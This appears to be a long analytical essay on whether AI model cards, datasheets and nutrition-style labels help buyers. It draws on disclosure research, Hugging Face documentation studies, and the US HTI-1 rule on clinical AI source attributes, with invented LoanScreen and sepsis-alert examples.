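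In 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement on when a company's claims about the accuracy, objectivity or suitability of an AI system become deceptive under the FTC Act. According to PYMNTS's *AI Oversight Enters a Crucial Summer of Deadlines*, the statement deals partly with systems that behave differently from the way their makers market them. Such a mismatch would be much easier to prove against a model card with test results by group than against a slogan.

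The threat of enforcement also gives providers a reason to be vague. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face whose weights anyone can download. Safety sections often consisted of disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", with no account of how the model was tested or where it failed. Nobody could prove such a disclaimer false, so a lawyer worried about liability might prefer it to a table of results. Enforcement could therefore make cards less informative unless regulators or buyers insist on particular figures.

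A card's limits on use can be equally hard to enforce against customers. Chae and colleagues point out that acceptable-use rules generally do not bind anyone unless the licence includes them, and that American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. The words "Not for mortgages" on LoanScreen's card may therefore not stop a lender from using it for mortgages, though the vendor could still cite them afterwards to shift the blame. Both sides are safest if important claims are in the contract.

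### What banks want from their vendors

Banks have been unusually explicit about wanting labels. The U.S. Department of the Treasury (2024) interviewed 42 financial and technology companies for a report on AI in finance. The report proposed a "nutrition label" for AI systems from outside vendors, showing what data went into training, where that data came from and what happens to any data the buyer submits. The standard model card omits the last item, which a bank needs to know if it sends its customers' records to a vendor. The Treasury also found that large institutions were building their own AI, while smaller ones often lacked the data to do so. Smaller institutions are therefore likely to depend most on vendors' labels and to have the fewest experts to read them.

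Two years later, on March 26, 2026, the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council (FSSCC), an industry body, released a paper on "Data Nutrition Labeling" written with the bank PNC. According to ABA Banking Journal's *FSSCC releases additional AI resources for financial institutions* (2026), the paper recommends a structured way to evaluate the quality of data for AI. An accompanying video helps staff make the business case for the label to their colleagues. Wolf & Company's *AI Explainability* lists the labels among the measures in the sector's separate guidance on explaining AI decisions. In September, Crosman's *Do banks need a nutrition label for their AI model data?* (2026) reported that the idea was starting to become popular.

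Other financial bodies have made similar requests. A framework from the trade-finance association ITFA (2025) includes a sample model card and requirements for AI vendors. AFME, which represents banks in Europe's wholesale markets, asks vendors to disclose generative AI features, give notice before releasing new ones and explain how they use a customer's data.

Regulation gives compliance staff a reason to collect these documents. AFME points out that European rules make financial institutions responsible for managing the risks that their technology vendors bring. In the United States, the OCC (2026), which regulates national banks, has given its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", including in credit decisions. The framework has sections on vendor risk and documentation, so a bank that expects an examiner's questions has good reason to ask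 its vendors the same ones.

All this is good evidence of demand for labels, but it doesn't show whether they change what banks buy. A bank could collect a label from every vendor and still sign the same contracts it would have signed without them.

### When the vendor cannot answer or the buyer cannot refuse

Professional readers also need accurate entries, which vendors may be unable to supply. Software vendors may face the same problem. The American cybersecurity agency CISA has updated a standard that asks them to list every component in their products, including code borrowed from others. Pape (2026), in *Bank tech vendors need to start writing nutrition labels*, reports that two researchers think today's tools cannot produce such a list.

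Training data may be harder still to trace. Chae and colleagues describe models trained partly on the output or feedback of other models, and developers rarely disclose this in any standard way. If LoanScreen's vendor had built on such a model, the vendor could answer every question honestly and still not know where much of the training data came from.

The buyer also needs some bargaining power. A lender choosing among four vendors can refuse to sign until it sees results by group, but one whose banking software comes with LoanScreen built in can only ask for them. AFME's paper sensibly proposes that vendors let customers switch AI features on and off. A lender could then reject a badly documented model without replacing all its other software.

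Size alone may not give buyers the power to get explanations from vendors. WatersTechnology's *US banks seek to open vendors' black box on green data* describes how the country's largest banks, in the Federal Reserve's first climate scenario analysis, complained that they could see little of how outside vendors' climate-risk models worked. If banks of that size cannot get an explanation, a small lender is unlikely to get one. The Bank for International Settlements' *In data we trust?* (2026) warns that dependence on outside firms, and the concentration of the market among a few major providers, worsen banks' concerns about AI data.

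If demand improves documentation, popular models should have fuller cards. Chae and colleagues provide a rough test of this. They found that popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how much the cards covered. Who made the model mattered much more, and cards from Meta and Google tended to use more safety-related terms than those for the Chinese model family Qwen. Similarly, Bhat and colleagues found in 2022 that the 100 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face were no better documented than the next 270.

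These results are evidence against the idea that popularity alone creates pressure for better cards. They are weaker evidence against the idea that professional buyers create that pressure, because people who download a free model usually haven't negotiated with anyone. Chae and colleagues also measured coverage by counting keywords, which is a crude way to judge whether a card would satisfy a compliance department. A better test would compare the documents vendors provide before and after a large customer makes documentation a condition of purchase.

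### The form filled in afterwards

Another difficulty is that teams often ask someone to complete the card only after they have built the model and chosen a release date, when nobody wants to find a problem. Bhat and colleagues examined the documentation of 132 models and concluded that it was "an afterthought at best". Hugging Face staff had written at least four of the cards for the models' makers. Some entries showed little thought. In its ethics section, one company said only that it had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data. Leaving out such data does not remove bias, because income or postcode can stand in for it, and it can prevent the company from measuring the bias that remains.

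Defenders of documentation reply that this is a problem of timing. Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset creators to read the datasheet questions before collecting any data, and DocML puts the model card beside the code for the same reason. A company can go further and require results broken down by group before it approves a release.

Even a late card has some value to outsiders, because it puts claims on record that a buyer can compare with a rival's. But it cannot include results from a test that nobody ran. If the lender asks for LoanScreen's results among young self-employed applicants before signing, the vendor may run the test to avoid losing the sale. If the lender asks a year later, it will probably get only the results the vendor already has.

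## The view that labels go unread or mislead

Sceptics doubt that better timing would make the model card useful. They expect most people to ignore LoanScreen's card no matter when the vendor writes it, and many of those who do read it to misunderstand it. They also worry that a vendor who has published the 68% figure will feel less need to fix the model. Much of their evidence comes from decades of loan papers, medical consent forms and privacy notices, which lawmakers introduced with similar hopes.

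### The case against mandated disclosure

The American law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider have made the fullest version of the argument. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) examines laws that require a better-informed party, such as a lender or a doctor, to give the other party a standard set of facts before a decision. They found several hundred such laws in California, Michigan and Illinois alone. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) states their conclusion that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

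People avoid reading labels, often because they would rather not make the decision. In one study that Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite, patients scored 80 out of 100 for wanting information but only 33 for wanting to make their own medical decisions. A loan officer using LoanScreen may also prefer not to decide, since the lender probably bought it to save its staff from analysing every application.

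People who do read labels often lack the background to interpret the facts. In another study, people choosing a health plan saw high rates of hospital stays for pneumonia and thought the plan was generous about approving treatment. The rates actually suggested that the plan had failed to vaccinate its members. Readers could similarly misinterpret LoanScreen's 92% accuracy if they don't know that approving everybody would score 90%. Extra facts do not always help experts either. When expert handicappers predicted horse races, more information made them more confident, but they did no better with 40 variables than with five.

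Ben-Shahar and Schneider's "trump card" is that people are given too many disclosures to read. They imagine a man, Chris Consumer, who reads every one he meets in a day, including the warning on the toaster cord, the towing company's policies and 3,350 words of terms on a newspaper's website. He falls asleep over his mortgage papers and misses half the football. Each document might be worth reading if he had nothing else to do. A lender with 20 AI products would have 20 model cards, and an experiment that asks people to read one card in a quiet room won't detect the problem of having too many.

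These critics object to compulsory disclosure, but they accept that information sometimes helps people decide. Most model cards are voluntary, so the complaints about lawmakers do not apply to them, but the complaints about readers still do.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

A warning might make even a reader who skips the details more cautious. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether a warning about an adviser's motives protects the person taking the advice. According to Cain's dissertation of the same title, 147 Carnegie Mellon University students acted as either advisers or guessers. Advisers examined six jars of coins closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Guessers received an adviser's written suggestion, then saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away.

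The researchers paid every guesser for accuracy. They paid some advisers for the guesser's accuracy too, but paid others more when the guesser guessed too high. Some guessers whose advisers earned more from high guesses received a note in large bold type explaining how the adviser was paid, and the others did not.

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy, disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
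|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guesser's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosing the conflict of interest raised the advisers' suggestions by $4.00. Guessers trusted the advice less, but the gap between their estimates and the suggestions grew by only about $2.50. Their errors were 30% larger than without disclosure. They also earned less while the advisers earned more, although these differences fell just short of statistical significance.

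The jars were worth $18.16 on average, so the warned guessers were almost exactly right as a group. Individually they did worse because some guessed much too high and others much too low. People also tended to underestimate the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them towards the truth. A follow-up with 261 people avoided this problem by using houses that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers with a hidden incentive to inflate suggested $236,137 on average, and those who had to disclose it suggested $255,394. Cain reports that disclosure affected earnings much as it had before.

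The researchers suggest that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the other person to discount what they say. They also suggest that advisers may feel "morally licensed", meaning that misleading someone seems fair once they have given a warning. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both explanations in later experiments.

LoanScreen's vendor could feel licensed in the same way. Once the 68% figure is published, its engineers might leave the fault alone because customers "know about it", and its sales staff might push the product on lenders with many young self-employed applicants. But the analogy is loose, because a model card usually discloses a weakness in the product rather than the seller's motives, and publishing a card will not make LoanScreen's recommendations more biased. The coin-jar experiment makes licensing at AI companies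 plausible, but only a study of providers could show that it happens.

Evidence on disclosure in other settings is mixed. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020), Cain and Banker acknowledge that laboratory experiments have produced conflicting results on whether disclosure backfires. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make the adviser's lying unrealistically obvious. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), by Deck and Tracy, describes research on laws that make drug companies disclose payments to doctors. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions for several types of drug, both branded and generic. The federal law barely changed average payments and led companies to pay more money to fewer doctors. Deck and Tracy also ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure may be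 unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

### Why AI may be harder to label than food

LoanScreen does one job, so its card can list the jobs it should not do. A general-purpose chat model is much harder to describe, because the same lender might use one to summarise payslips, draft refusal letters and answer customers in Spanish. The template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) includes a question about whether a model is for specific tasks or is a "general-purpose tool", and gives researchers, developers, businesses and educators as examples of intended users. A provider could truthfully choose "general-purpose tool" and list all four groups, and the lender would learn almost nothing. A list of uses to avoid would be more informative, but Puhlfürß and colleagues found that while nearly all cards list intended uses, fewer cover uses to avoid.

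Testing every use separately would be impractical. Even 20 tasks, 10 languages and five groups of users make 1,000 combinations. LoanScreen's 68% is based on 400 test cases. Testing each combination that many times would take 400,000 cases, and each result would still be uncertain by about five percentage points either way.

Providers of general models therefore report benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It gives the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators, so the examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A good score on those questions would not predict how a model handles larger numbers. *EvalSafetyGap*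 (2026) adds that a benchmark can produce the same score every time and still leave out much of what it is supposed to measure.

Benchmark scores can still help a buyer. A model that scores far higher than its rival on many benchmarks is probably better at reading payslips too. But the lender also needs to know how often the model will misread a payslip, and to find that out, the lender would have to test it on the payslips it handles.

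Models also change after release. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further and publish the result, and Chae and colleagues warn of "documentation decay", in which safety information becomes separated from the modified versions. A food maker that changes its recipe has to update the label, but someone who modifies a downloaded model may publish it without the original card.

Finally, an informed buyer may have nothing better to choose. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers often train general models on as much of the internet as possible. Every model that writes news well may have learned from copyrighted articles, so a customer who objects to this could read every label and still not find an alternative.

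### Publishing a label instead of fixing the product

A label can be harmful even if nobody reads it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that lawmakers who require a disclosure tend to think their work is done, and so avoid harder and more controversial measures. A required disclosure form can also weaken existing protections. American courts can strike out an oppressive contract term partly because the seller hid it, but it is harder to argue that the term was hidden when the seller handed over the required form. In a later essay, *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), Ben-Shahar and Schneider urge policymakers to ask which problems need real regulation. For LoanScreen, the alternative to a card that discloses the 68% might be a rule against selling a model that performs so badly for one group.

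Honest disclosure can also make a careful company look bad. American colleges have to publish crime statistics, and those that police more and encourage students to report crimes uncover more crime. Ben-Shahar and Schneider note that these colleges then look more dangerous. Similarly, a vendor that tests its model on 30 groups of borrowers will probably find more failures than a rival that tests on two, so its card will look worse.

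AI providers may also be tempted to disclose so much that the warning means nothing. Shen and colleagues write that when food makers had to disclose sesame, more of them began reporting it as an ingredient, because over-reporting was less likely to bring a penalty. An AI provider could do the same by listing every imaginable limitation, or thousands of data sources in no useful order.

Preparing labels costs money that providers could spend on the product. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a hospital that spent $114,528 to set up a programme to comply with one disclosure law, about patients' wishes for future care. Much of the cost is fixed, so small vendors pay more per customer. The burden on developers also came up in the debate over the United States rule on clinical AI, which the health department repealed in October 2026. However, the cost argument depends on the claim that labels do little,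 since the money would be well spent if preparing the card led the vendor to fix LoanScreen.

### Replies to the sceptics

Defenders of labels say that sceptics have collected badly designed disclosures and blamed disclosure in general. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider ignore many cases in which disclosure seems to work. The five-step food scale that improved people's shopping baskets is a likely example. In Boston University's interview, Indaburu contrasts Nutri-Score, which appears beside the food, with a French environmental score for clothing, where a shopper who sees "400 points" on a shirt has no idea whether that is a lot.

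Ben-Shahar and Schneider reply that experts have tried to simplify disclosures for decades with disappointing results. Complicated subjects need either technical words or many simple ones, and a long document puts people off. This seems true of a two-page model card but less true of a grade, which avoids the problem by leaving out most of the information.

The second reply, which Chae and colleagues make, is that mandated disclosure fails mainly with consumers, whereas model cards are for technically capable developers. The audiences do differ, but professionals take shortcuts too. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a study of the specialists who choose health plans for large employers. Only about a fifth used any system for weighing costs against quality, and 12% based their decision on a single factor such as price.

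A few expert readers could still protect everyone else. Shen and colleagues criticize current disclosure rules, but want the rules to serve journalists, academics and nonprofits who can explain the information to the public. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that watchdogs need compulsory disclosures, because watchdogs can test products themselves. They can often test an AI system's accuracy too, but testing can't reveal whether people consented to the use of their data, so for that they depend on what the provider discloses.

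Defenders can also point out that people without a label still have beliefs about a product. A lender who has never seen LoanScreen's card may rely on the vendor's reputation, a polished demonstration or an assumption that somebody must have checked it. A label that many people misunderstand could still be better than relying on these. The sceptics' evidence of misreading therefore shows little about whether labels help unless it includes a comparison with what people assume when they see no label.

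### The questions that divide the three views

The three views disagree about matters of fact, and evidence exists on most of them.

1. Do developers read model cards and datasheets, and use them when choosing? Both the view that labels help users choose and the view that they work through professionals need at least some of them to do so.
2. Does a legal requirement get labels to professional buyers who use them, at a reasonable cost? The United States rule on clinical AI is an unusually direct test.
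3. Do readers understand what a label tells them, including what a figure leaves out?
4. Do people with a label make better decisions than people without one? Relevant evidence includes simulated purchases and an experiment that warned people about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users.
5. Do labels make people trust AI too much? A label could help buyers compare products and still lead them to rely too heavily on the one they choose.
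6. Are published labels complete and true? If they are not, readers who understand and follow them may do worse than those who ignore them.
7. Does anyone check labels and keep them current? The view that labels work through makers depends heavily on this, because a provider has little to fear from a claim that nobody will test.

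## Whether developers read and use model cards and datasheets

If labels help anyone choose, they should help engineers and software developers, who can at least follow a table of test results. Whether they do is hard to find out, because Hugging Face's download counts don't show who read the card first, and researchers have observed people reading these documents only in small studies.

For a long time, developers often had no model card or datasheet to read. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) found that 60% of the models and 72% of the datasets on Hugging Face had no card in July 2022.

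### How developers choose a model

In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted nearly 2.7 million public models on Hugging Face in February 2026, so developers have to narrow the field before model cards can help them choose. Many people seem to ask a colleague which model to use. *HugSelect* (2026) proposes a tool that weighs several criteria at once, because the site's size makes choosing by hand difficult.

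For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers recruited through the University of Waterloo and personal contacts. Seven said they chose language models mainly on other people's recommendations, and one put the share of recommendations at 90%. Another picked ChatGPT because it was the first model to catch on in the lab. Some chose a well-known brand, and one read the vendor's technical documentation to find a model for analysing video.

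Leaderboards, which rank models by test scores or users' votes, mattered less than their prominence suggests. Five of the eight participants had known little or nothing about them. The participants generally distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide. Seven wanted leaderboards to show what each model costs to use. The standard model card has no section for this either.

Staff at the City of Amsterdam had similar trouble with scores. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) describes interviews with 18 of them, from data scientists to policymakers. Even the technically skilled ones found leaderboards unintuitive and could not tell what a score would mean for their own project. They also said that raw scores would tempt them to choose the top model, even if another would work as well in practice and fit the city's values better. A model card with one prominent figure, such as LoanScreen's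 92%, could have the same effect.

Both sets of interviews were mostly about leaderboards, so they are weak evidence about cards. But Sadeghi and colleagues also asked people to describe the last time they chose a model, and their choices depended mainly on coworkers and personal experience. A card can still influence people who don't read it. If one engineer in a lab reads the card and seven others take that engineer's advice, the card has influenced eight choices.

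### Popular models have longer cards

If developers go by cards, models with good cards should be more popular, and they are, though the link is weak. Wu and colleagues studied 66,909 Hugging Face models, leaving out very new ones, small ones and those with fewer than two likes. They compared the most-downloaded 10% with the bottom 80%. The median card had 451 words in the popular group and 234 in the unpopular group. But the groups overlapped so much that, if one model were picked at random from each, the popular one would have the longer card only about 65% of the time.

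Popular models' cards also had more sample code and more links to research papers and to code on GitHub, all of which help a developer get a model running. The two groups barely differed in whether a model's metadata listed test results or named a dataset, which a careful buyer would want to know. Popular cards may therefore serve mainly as instruction manuals. However, some makers put their results in the text, where this measure would miss them, and 12 of the 18 popular cards that Wu and colleagues read by hand discussed intended uses, limitations or risks.

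Chae and colleagues found almost no such link, but they studied only the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models. Wu and colleagues compared popular models with a much larger group of unpopular ones, which makes differences easier to see.

Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, also tested whether the popular, well-documented models performed well. They took the 500 most-downloaded models for sentiment analysis, which classify text as positive, negative or neutral. Four people checked 39 items on each card, and the researchers ran the models on tweets, Amazon reviews and financial news.

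| What they compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Completeness of the card and downloads | 0.62 |
| Completeness of the card and performance | 0.02 to 0.23 |
| Downloads and performance, models as published | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Downloads and performance, after further training on the test's own kind of data | −0.15 to 0.21 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. A developer who chose the model with the fullest card, or the one with the most downloads, would do only slightly better than one who picked at random from the 500.

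These figures probably make developers look worse at choosing models than they are. Kadasi and colleagues' main example of undeserved popularity is "german-sentiment-bert", which ranked 12th for downloads but 266th for performance on the easier tweets. The tweets are in English, and the people who downloaded the model presumably had German text to analyse, so they may have chosen well. Kadasi and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be popular because it suits a particular task.

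None of this shows that a longer card brings in users. A famous company might write long cards but would get many downloads without them. Kadasi and colleagues point out that popularity could also be the cause, because people who maintain a popular model have more reason to document it. Wu and colleagues could not control for a maker's reputation beyond its type, such as company or university, and warn that their results are not causal. They did find a hint that the maker matters. They trained a program to tell popular models from unpopular ones using 26 features of each model and its card. Given one of each, it ranked the popular one higher 86% of the time. When they trained it on one type of maker and tested it on another, that figure fell by about 17 percentage points on average.

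### Adding cards to 42 models

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) surveyed Hugging Face and found that models with cards drew 90.5% of all downloads. To test whether cards lead to more downloads, they selected 42 models from 2021 and 2022 that ranked among the 5,000 most downloaded and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each model. The cards averaged almost 600 words and took about 40 minutes each.

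The new cards went online in two batches in November 2022. The researchers compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models that got no new card. They divided each model's downloads by its earlier average so that a few very popular models would not dominate the results. They estimated a card's effect as the change among models with new cards minus the change among the comparison models.

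| Week the cards went online | Models given cards | Change in their downloads (95% interval) | Change in comparison models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 7 | 26 | +2.2% (−1.5 to 5.9) | +2.4% (0.5 to 4.4) |
| November 14 | 16 | +29.0% (10.6 to 47.5) | No significant change |

Downloads rose in the second batch by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.01), but the new cards made no difference in the first batch, which was larger. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. That explanation is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving (November 24 that year) fell within three weeks of both batches, and downloads of the comparison models were measured over the same holiday.

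The 29% figure therefore doesn't represent the whole experiment. The simple average across all 42 models is a rise of about 12%, nearly all of it from the second batch. The average rise falls to about 3% when the first batch's result gets more weight because it is more precise.

Something other than the cards could also have caused the rise. The researchers chose the comparison models at random from those that qualified, but they do not report randomly choosing which models would get cards. If whoever wrote the cards preferred models that were easy to describe or already attracting interest, those models might have gained users anyway. With only 16 models in the second batch, a popular tutorial or new application that used a few of them could have made a noticeable difference.

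Even if adding a model card does increase downloads, the increase may not come from people reading it. A new card gives search engines more text to match and makes the model look recently updated, so more people may come across it. Download counts also include automatic requests from software, which can fetch the same model repeatedly for one user.

More importantly, downloads can rise without people choosing better models. Liang and colleagues did not check whether the new users had picked a model that suited their task, or whether they had passed over a better one with a worse card. A good card should sometimes lead people to reject a model. If lenders understood LoanScreen's card, those with many young self-employed applicants would look elsewhere. LoanScreen would lose customers, which would look like a failure in an experiment that counted only downloads, even though the lenders had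 made better choices.

Liang and colleagues called for larger randomised studies. The studies by Kadasi and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues are larger, but neither group changed any cards, so the study of 42 models is still more direct evidence on whether a card attracts users.

### Engineers with and without a datasheet

Datasheets are meant to help readers notice problems in the data as well as choose between datasets. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* describes interviews with 14 practitioners at one technology company and notes that there is little research on whether such formats meet practitioners' needs. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) ran an experiment with 23 machine-learning engineers and students and randomly assigned 11 of them to receive a datasheet.

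All 23 engineers got the same task. A chain of jewellery shops wanted a model that could find faces in its camera footage, and later one that could recognise repeat offenders and "suspicious behavior". The engineers received 171 photographs of faces, about 71% of them of men and 89% of white people, and had about 25 minutes to plan their approach while thinking aloud. The datasheet disclosed that the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, and that the people in them had not necessarily agreed to their publication. It left out other problems that Boyd had planted in the task, such as the privacy of the shops' customers.

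Ten of the 11 engineers opened the datasheet without being prompted. Three exclaimed at its length and turned to something else, but all three returned to it when they had questions about the data. People may be less diligent at work, where no researcher is listening.

Boyd recorded when each engineer first mentioned an ethical problem.

| First mention of an ethical problem | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
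|---|---|---|
| Unprompted, while working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview afterwards, before any question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| After a direct question about ethical or legal issues | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

If the datasheet made no difference, random assignment would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 15% of the time. But there is some more direct evidence that it helped. Four of the seven engineers who spoke up unprompted were reading the datasheet at the time. Two of them raised concerns about biased data while reading technical answers, such as how the creators had selected the photographs, so datasheet questions may be useful even when they aren't about ethics.

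By the end of the interview, everyone without a datasheet had also raised a problem. The only engineer who never did had a datasheet but didn't open it. It seems most of these engineers could already recognise the problems, and the datasheet mainly led them to mention one sooner. A colleague who asked the right question might have the same effect, but at many companies nobody will ask. Boyd also suggests that some engineers may have noticed a problem but not mentioned it because they thought it was irrelevant to the task. If so, the datasheet gave them a reason to bring it up.

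Boyd ran the sessions in July 2020, during the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd. Race and policing were constantly in the news, which may have made everyone more alert.

It is much less clear whether the datasheet changed what the engineers would do. Boyd could not compare the groups because too few engineers proposed a remedy unprompted. When the interviews are included, four engineers suggested finding a different dataset, and all four had a datasheet. Six suggested keeping a human involved in the system's decisions, but four of those six had no datasheet, and one of those four also considered stopping the project. With so many possible remedies, some would be more common in one group by chance. The engineers also only had to talk about their plans, and none had to tell a manager that the project needed new photographs.

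People who notice a problem may still pursue a poor solution. Two engineers who worried about the lack of darker-skinned people considered artificially darkening the photographs of lighter-skinned ones. The engineer with a datasheet soon decided that this was a bad idea because facial features also differ, while the engineer without one started looking for ways to do it.

This was a small experiment, like Bhat and colleagues' trial of DocML. Showing that datasheets change engineers' choice of data would take a larger experiment with real projects and deadlines.

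### Analysts without machine-learning training

Many people who now choose models have never studied machine learning. Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Model Cards*, began by showing different kinds of cards to ten experts in machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. Only six of the ten had come across model cards before. All of them doubted that an analyst without their training would understand a standard card or know what to do with it.

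The researchers then recruited 20 analysts who used such models at work but had no degree-level training in machine learning, statistics or computer science. Half of them programmed regularly. Each analyst explored the Hugging Face card for a model that classifies text as positive or negative. Almost half could not tell from the card what the model did. Four took it for a general text classifier and could not predict what it would output, and one mistook the training dataset for the model. Three of those who got it right were not confident in their answer.

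The analysts had to piece together information about this model from two cards because its makers had adapted it from a more general language model. Many models on Hugging Face have a similar history, so this confusion is probably common. Analysts who regularly programmed and those who did not gave broadly similar responses.

The researchers' alternative was an interactive card that opened with a short plain-language summary and hid the technical details until the reader asked for them. Analysts could type in their own sentences, see how the model classified them and record whether they agreed. They could also check the model's performance on particular groups of sentences, and the card warned them when a group was too small for a reliable result. A similar card for LoanScreen might let a loan officer enter a few past applicants and compare the recommendations with what happened.

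Of the 20 analysts, 18 found the interactive card easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. They gave these opinions just after the tool's designers had demonstrated it. Everyone also saw the standard card first, so they already knew something about the model when they saw the new one. The researchers did not test whether anyone chose a better model. Interactivity accounted for only part of the benefit, since analysts also liked the clearer wording and layout, which would take little effort to add to an ordinary card.

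The sections on ethics and misuse helped least. The interactive card offered sample sentences about sensitive groups. Only four analysts thought these features could start a discussion, and most people preferred to test their own examples. One asked how anyone could know which uses were unintended. Two worried that more guidance on ethics and safety would give readers a false sense of security.

The analysts described how they would use a card at work. One said they would give up after 30 to 40 seconds if finding an answer took too much effort. Another imagined opening six or seven cards at once, mainly to rule out unsuitable models. Eighteen of the 20 said without prompting that the interactive card would help them explain a model to other people, such as managers who had to approve it.

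Hugging Face now lets model makers add example inputs to a card and link a model to a demonstration that runs in the browser. In Wu and colleagues' data, both features were about as common among unpopular models as among popular ones. They therefore don't seem to make a model much more popular, though they could still help the people who use them understand the model they are choosing.

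## The United States rule on model cards for clinical AI

Model cards are optional on Hugging Face, but in January 2025 the United States government made them compulsory for a large class of medical software, so that hospitals could find out how the AI tools inside it worked. Later that year it proposed dropping the requirement, partly because it had found no evidence that anyone used the cards, and it finalised the repeal in October 2026. The requirement amounted to a large trial of mandatory labels, although nobody planned it as one or arranged to measure the results.

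### What the rule required

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, runs a certification programme for electronic health record software. Participation is voluntary, but hospitals and doctors need certified software for some Medicare programmes, so large vendors have little choice but to take part. The National Law Review reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software.

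ONC (2024) added the AI requirements in a rule known as HTI-1. The requirements cover predictive tools, meaning software that learns patterns from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, classification or recommendation. A vendor had to provide 31 items of information, called source attributes, for each predictive tool it supplied as part of its certified product. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) sets out the criterion, which divides the attributes into nine groups. The right-hand column below shows an invented card for an alert that warns nurses about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

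| Group | Items | Sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Built and paid for by the record vendor; gives a risk score from 0 to 100 |
| Purpose | 4 | For adults on general wards; prompts a nurse to examine the patient |
| Uses to avoid, known risks | 2 | Not for children or maternity wards |
| Development and inputs | 4 | Trained on patients at three university hospitals; uses age and sex but not race |
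| Steps to ensure fairness | 2 | Vendor compared error rates by age, sex and race before release |
| Outside validation | 4 | A university tested the alert at two community hospitals |
| Measures of performance | 5 | Catches 80% of cases at the university hospitals and 60% at the community hospitals; no study of deaths |
| Monitoring | 4 | Vendor checks accuracy once a year; no results yet from the buyer's own patients |
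| Updates | 2 | Retrained every two years |

Suppose a community hospital admits 10,000 adults a year and 600 of them develop sepsis. The card also gives the share of patients without sepsis who set off a false alarm, which was 10% at the university hospitals and 15% at the community hospitals.

| Expected in a year | If the alert works as it did at the university hospitals | If it works as it did at the community hospitals |
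|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases caught | 480 | 360 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 120 | 240 |
| False alarms | 940 | 1,410 |
| Alerts for each case caught | 3.0 | 4.9 |

The right-hand column is probably the better forecast for this hospital. On those figures, the alert would miss twice as many cases as a buyer who saw only the 80% would expect, and nurses would answer about five alerts to find one real case. A drop like this is realistic. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan found that a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a leading vendor of hospital record software, missed about two-thirds of the sepsis cases at their hospital. Before switching the alert on, the hospital could ask the vendor to run it silently on the hospital's own patients for a few months.

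HTI-1 also required vendors to analyse the validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy of each predictive tool they supplied, take steps to reduce the risks they found, and have policies for the data involved. This work could have improved a tool even if no hospital opened its model card. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) notes that vendors had to disclose these risk management practices publicly.

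### Who could open a card

HTI-1 required vendors to give "a limited set of identified users" access to the card, Healthcare Dive reported when ONC finalised the rule in December 2023. It did not require vendors to show the card to everyone who received an alert, although much of the later argument was about whether doctors and nurses read the cards while treating patients. According to HIMSS, the identified users also had to be able to write and revise the entries. A hospital that tested the sepsis alert on its own patients could therefore add the result to the card for later users to see.

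The cards could have large gaps because ONC allowed vendors to mark some attributes as unavailable, including everything about outside validation and all results from outside or local data. In the example, the card could have shown only the better result, 80%, though a suspicious buyer would ask why the outside result was missing.

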